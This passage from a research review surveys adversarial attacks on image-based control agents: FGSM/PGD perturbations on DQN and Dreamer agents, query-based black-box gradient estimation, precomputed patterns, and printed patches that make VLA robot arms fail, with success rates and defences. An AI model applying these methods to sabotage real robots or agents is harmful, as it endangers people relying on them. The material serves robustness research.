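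To make such a small change, the attacker must act inside the agent's software, after it has converted the picture to real numbers, unless the software keeps fractions when it shrinks the console's original frame. In that case, editing the original frame could also work, because each pixel of the small picture averages several original pixels, and changing one of those by a full step shifts the average by less than a step.

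Rounding doesn't stop slightly larger perturbations. At ε = 0.005, FGSM moves each pixel by 1.275 steps, which rounds to 1. At ε = 0.01 it moves each by 2.55, which rounds to 3. One step can be enough, since PGD with ε = 1/255 ruined the play of Li and colleagues' undefended DQN agents. (PGD can leave pixels at fractional values, so rounding might weaken that attack a little.)

Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran FGSM with ε = 0.005 against DQN agents and measured the reward over the first 500 frames. It fell from 6 to −14 in Pong and from 43 to 2 in Enduro, a racing game. Perturbations computed on a different policy lowered the reward as much in Pong and almost as much in Enduro, where it fell to 5. The 8-bit limit therefore prevents an attacker who works with ordinary image files or video from using the smallest perturbations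 of 2017, but invisible attacks are still possible.

### Attackers who can only query the agent

Pan and colleagues also consider a black-box attacker who can query the agent, as when a company ships it to customers as a finished program. This attacker can estimate the loss gradient by nudging one pixel at a time and measuring how the loss L responds:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i} \approx \frac{L(s+\delta e_i) - L(s-\delta e_i)}{2\delta}$$

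Here s is the picture, δ is the size of the nudge, and $e_i$ is a vector that is 1 at pixel i and 0 elsewhere. Each pixel takes two queries, so an 84-by-84 picture takes 14,112. At a millisecond per query, the attacker would need about 14 seconds for a single frame.

An attacker can save queries by measuring the gradient at a random sample of pixels and then exploring only the neighbours of those with large gradients. This was tested on a DQN agent in TORCS, a driving simulator, where the agent earned a reward of 571 over 500 frames without an attack. With ε = 0.05, FGSM lowered the reward to 6 when the gradient was computed from the weights and to 12 when it was estimated from queries covering every pixel. The sampled estimate lowered it to 43 with about 3,500 queries per frame, which is still far too slow to use while the agent is driving.

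### Perturbations prepared in advance

Kos and Song found that a perturbation still works when an attacker reuses it for the next nine frames. Pan and colleagues averaged the gradient over the first few frames, computed a single perturbation from it and added that to every later frame of the run. In TORCS at ε = 0.05, ten frames were enough to reduce the agent's reward to 8.6 when they used the agent's weights and to 9.4 when they used only queries. Random noise of the same size did no harm, with a reward of 582.

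A fixed pattern needs no computation while the agent acts. Unlike Tekgul and Marchal's FGSM attacker, an attacker who uses a fixed pattern also doesn't have to overwrite the agent's memory, because the stored frames already contain the pattern added when they arrived.

An attacker can save queries by using fewer frames, but the choice of frames matters. From the first 60 frames, Pan and colleagues took the 12 in which the agent's Q-values differed most between actions. A pattern computed from those lowered the reward to 30, whereas one computed from the 12 frames with the smallest differences lowered it only to 303. With their reduced-query gradient estimate, the 12 best frames take about 71,000 queries, while the full estimate for all 60 frames would take about 847,000.

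The TORCS results may make the method look more effective than it is, because ε = 0.05 is about 13 grey levels and can be visible. The next table compares the query-only pattern with FGSM at smaller perturbation sizes in other tasks. FGSM here uses the agent's weights and computes a new perturbation for each frame.

| Task | ε | No attack | FGSM on each frame | Pattern prepared in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
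| Pong | 0.005 | 6 | −14 | −9 |
| Enduro | 0.005 | 43 | 2 | 27 |
| Enduro | 0.01 | 43 | 2 | 11 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.005 | 8,257 | 3,448 | 8,264 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.01 | 8,257 | 980 | 1,498 |

The prepared pattern is weaker in every row, and at the smaller size it has no effect on HalfCheetah, the only task here without images. It is weaker partly because the agent plays the first 60 frames undisturbed while the attacker collects data.

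### A printed patch on a small robot

An attacker who can't alter the data between the camera and the network has to change the scene. A faint pattern over the whole picture is hardly possible, because the change must survive printing, camera noise, and changes in light and viewing angle. Physical attacks instead make large changes to a small part of the picture, so they resemble the L1 attack that drew a false ball in Pong more than they resemble the original FGSM.

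Pan and colleagues tested such a patch on an Anki Vector, a toy robot with a camera. The robot had learned through DQN to drive around a closed playground by going forward, turning left or turning right, with a reward of 3 for moving forward and −10 for a collision. The researchers picked an action that leads to poor behaviour, such as a collision, and measured how often a printed patch caused that action when viewed from 50 angles between −60 and 60 degrees.

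Directly in front of the robot, a patch computed from the weights worked 55% of the time, and one computed using only queries worked 50% of the time. When the patch was to one side, higher or lower, the two rates were 33% to 48% and 29% to 38%. The test didn't include a harmless print for comparison. The robot has only three possible actions and might choose the bad one fairly often anyway, so the test shows that a physical attack is possible but not how strong it is.

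The same researchers consider changes to the physical environment a more realistic threat than changes to the observations. In simulation, they steered agents towards bad states of their choosing by altering body masses or road friction by up to 10%. Such an attacker needs no access to the camera or the software, and defences against perturbed images would not help.

### Agents that remember earlier pictures

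A DQN agent sees only the last four frames, so a perturbed frame soon drops out of its input. Other agents keep a longer memory. Dreamer is a family of agents that learn a world model, a network that predicts what will follow from each action, and train their policy on sequences the model imagines. At each step, a Dreamer agent updates an internal "latent" state,

$$s_t = F(s_{t-1},\, a_{t-1},\, e_t),$$

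from the previous state, the previous action and an encoding $e_t$ of the current picture. The actor chooses the next action from $s_t$. An error that one altered picture introduces can therefore pass into later states, even if the later pictures are clean.

Suppose each step keeps 80% of the previous error and each altered picture adds 1. The error from one altered picture falls to 0.11 after ten steps. If the attacker alters every picture, the errors build up to 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. Altering every second picture gives a peak of 2.8, and every sixth gives 1.4. In a real agent, the share that survives depends on the situation and the kind of error.

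Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, measured these effects. (They are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who introduced the SA-MDP.) They attacked four Dreamer agents on 20 simulated tasks with images as input. Ten tasks use a robot arm, for example to press a button or close a window. The other ten include balancing a pole and walking. The attacks used one FGSM step or ten PGD steps, with five different goals:

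- change the agent's distribution over actions;
- make the agent less certain which action to take;
- lower the critic's estimate of future reward;
- move the latent state away from its clean value;
- make the state inferred from the picture disagree with the one the world model predicted.

The benchmark's main measure is the share of the full score that an agent keeps, averaged over perturbation sizes. R2-Dreamer was the most robust agent. On the arm tasks, it kept 0.87 under random noise and 0.47 to 0.65 under the five attacks. On the other tasks, it kept 0.82 under noise and 0.35 to 0.42 under attack. Dreamer-Pro, the least robust, kept about 0.6 even under random noise.

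Attacks on the memory itself rarely did the most damage. Zhang and colleagues recorded the most damaging goal for each of the 80 pairs of agent and task. It was lowering the value estimate in 32 pairs and raising uncertainty in 28. The last two goals in the list, which target the world model, did the most damage in only 4 pairs each. It is a little surprising that the value attack worked so well, since the critic doesn't choose the actions, but the actor reads the same latent state, so an image that lowers the critic's estimate can also mislead the actor.

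To study how long the damage lasts, they perturbed only some of the frames in four tasks. These are R2-Dreamer's results, averaged over ε from 0 to 0.12:

| Perturbed frames | Random noise | Attack on the value estimate | Attack on the latent state |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| First half of the episode | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Second half | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Every second frame | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
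| Every fourth frame | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Every sixth frame | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Perturbing the first half of an episode does more damage than perturbing the second. Zhang and colleagues conclude that early errors stay in the latent state and affect decisions after the attack stops. A simpler explanation is that a walking robot that falls during the attack has to get up afterwards, whether or not it has a memory. The last two rows support this, because three clean frames between perturbed ones remove nearly all the damage. An error that fades so quickly is unlikely to account for losses over half an episode, although a long attack could leave a more lasting one. Resetting the latent state when the attack ends would separate the two causes.

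The perturbations are also large. With pixel values on the usual scale from 0 to 1, the nonzero sizes in that table correspond to 10 to 31 grey levels. Zhang and colleagues used perturbations of up to 41 levels when they tested transfer on one simple reaching task. Perturbations computed on one of the agents, Dreamer-InfoNCE, lowered the other three agents' scores by about 0.76 of the full score, while those computed on the basic Dreamer lowered the others' scores by about 0.55.

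### Searching for the strongest attack

*WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice of attack settings to avoid overstating how robust an agent is. The system starts from settings that worked on similar tasks, tries them on the agent, and uses a small language model to propose better ones. It chooses among several multi-step and search-based attacks, including parts of AutoAttack, but FGSM is not among them.

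The main target was DreamerV3, on 26 Atari games and 20 control tasks. The planned sizes ran from 2 to 20 grey levels, though the best attack in some games used 22 to 26. All of these survive rounding. The drop in score,

$$D = \frac{J_{\text{clean}} - J_{\text{attacked}}}{|J_{\text{clean}}| + 1},$$

is close to 1 when an agent loses everything, and can exceed 1 in games with negative scores. The average drop in Atari was 1.03, compared with 0.45 when the search tried settings at random. On the control tasks it was 0.68, compared with 0.35.

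Private Eye, where the drop was 7.1, inflates the Atari average. Without that game, the averages are 0.79 for the guided search and 0.41 for the random one. The medians, about 0.81 and 0.31, are a better summary. The guided search also ran longer, 106 minutes on average against 73, so part of its advantage may come from extra computing time.

In Freeway, no attack lowered the score, although the strongest one changed 52% of the agent's actions. The most likely reason is that this agent scored nothing even without an attack, since FGSM stopped Tekgul and Marchal's DQN agents from making any crossings. Guo and colleagues also provide good evidence that the number of changed actions is a poor measure of harm. In Pong, the best attack changed 32% of actions and made the agent lose practically every point. In Seaquest, the attack changed 65% of actions but lowered the score by only about 28%.

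Three other kinds of agent with world models were also vulnerable when tested on ten tasks per collection. The average drop was 0.54 in Atari and 0.40 on control tasks for DreamerV2, 0.62 on control tasks for TD-MPC2, and 0.55 in Atari for IRIS.

### Robots that follow written instructions

Much of the work on robots since 2025 concerns vision-language-action (VLA) models. A VLA model receives camera pictures, a written instruction such as "pick up the cup" and the positions of the robot's joints, and outputs movements. Most VLA models learn by imitating recorded demonstrations rather than from rewards (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*). Attacks on them therefore test whether control from images is fragile, but provide little evidence about whether reinforcement learning makes it more fragile.

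The attacks use a visible patch or object that stays in place while the robot moves. Even a harmless new object in the scene can disturb a robot, so a fair test also measures failures with a harmless patch. Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, made this comparison with patches that look like ordinary pictures. They tested OpenVLA, a widely used vision-language-action (VLA) model, on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. OpenVLA failed 23.5% of the time without a patch, 39.5% with a harmless patch, 86.0% with a patch computed only from the model's outputs, and 100% with one computed from its weights.

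The black-box attack used about 205,000 queries per patch, so it is realistic only if the attacker has a copy of the model or unlimited access to it. A second model, π0-FAST, failed 14.5% of the time without a patch, 20.8% with a harmless patch, and 100% with either kind of adversarial patch.

In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) computed patches without any access to the target policies. They used one policy, FastWAM, to make the patches and tested them unchanged on four others. The table below gives success rates over 400 simulated LIBERO trials each, with a square patch 25 centimetres wide. The last two columns give results for two versions of the patch.

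| Policy | No patch | Random pattern | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (source) | 95.5% | 62.3% | 35.3% | 32.5% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 41.8% | 36.8% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 41.3% | 38.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 49.3% | 50.0% |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.3% | 24.3% | 26.0% |

FastWAM, LaWAM and Cosmos Policy also learn to predict how the scene will change, whereas OpenVLA-OFT and π0 are VLA models. Transfer between such different policies is the strongest evidence here that an attacker may not need the target's weights. But the random pattern accounts for part of the loss. With it, FastWAM lost 33 percentage points and the other four policies lost between 7 and 17.

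Results also varied widely between tasks. In one group of ten tasks, Cosmos Policy always succeeded with the random pattern but succeeded only 7% or 8% of the time with the adversarial patches. In another group, it succeeded 89% of the time with the random pattern and 74% or 82% of the time with the adversarial patches. The position of the patches also mattered. When Liu and colleagues moved them away from the objects in the task, success rates stayed between 50% and 91%.

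Not every patch transfers between models. Liu and colleagues recomputed four earlier types of patch on FastWAM for comparison. LaWAM still succeeded in 88.5% of trials with one of them, only slightly less than the 92.3% with the random pattern.

### Tests on full-sized robot arms

Yang and colleagues used a textured ball with a radius of 3 centimetres. They optimised the texture in simulation, using only the models' outputs, which took about a week on one graphics processor. They printed the ball and placed it in the workspace of a real two-armed robot. Over five tasks, RDT's success rate fell from 43.2% to 17.6%, and π0's fell from 60.2% to 28.4%. These drops were about four fifths as large as in simulation, so most of the effect remained despite printing, real lighting and camera errors.

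It is less clear how much of the drop comes from the texture, because these results include no plain ball for comparison. In the simulated tests of Liu and colleagues and of Han and colleagues, harmless patterns lowered most policies' performance by 6 to 17 points. Performance on the real robot fell by 26 and 32 points, so the texture probably contributed, but perhaps by less than the full drop.

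Han and colleagues ran a small test with a better control. A Franka arm had to put a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped when the printed patch came into view, carried on when they removed the patch and stopped again when they put it back, so a coincidence is unlikely. But they tested only one task, which doesn't establish how often the patch would work elsewhere.

### Defences and real incidents

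The certificates of robustly trained agents don't cover patches, which can change a pixel from black to white.

A simpler defence is to clean up the image before it reaches the network. Zhang and colleagues tried JPEG compression, a smoothing filter and added noise on their Dreamer agents. Compression and smoothing recovered part of the lost score, but the benefit shrank when the attacker accounted for the defence. They helped least on the pole-balancing task, possibly because smoothing also blurs the thin pole the agent has to track. Han and colleagues report that their patches still work after common image transformations.

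Yang and colleagues propose adversarial training and real-time detection for VLA models, but they didn't test either. Their results suggest that using several cameras limits the harm. When the ball was in view of only one of the robot's three cameras, success rates in simulation fell by 14 to 19 points, compared with 31 to 40 when it was in view of all three.

All the failures described here happened in simulations or laboratories, and none of these studies reports such an attack on a robot in ordinary use. But an attack might be hard to recognise. In Yang and colleagues' real-robot tests, RDT failed 57% of the time with no adversarial object present, so an operator couldn't tell from a single failure whether someone had interfered.
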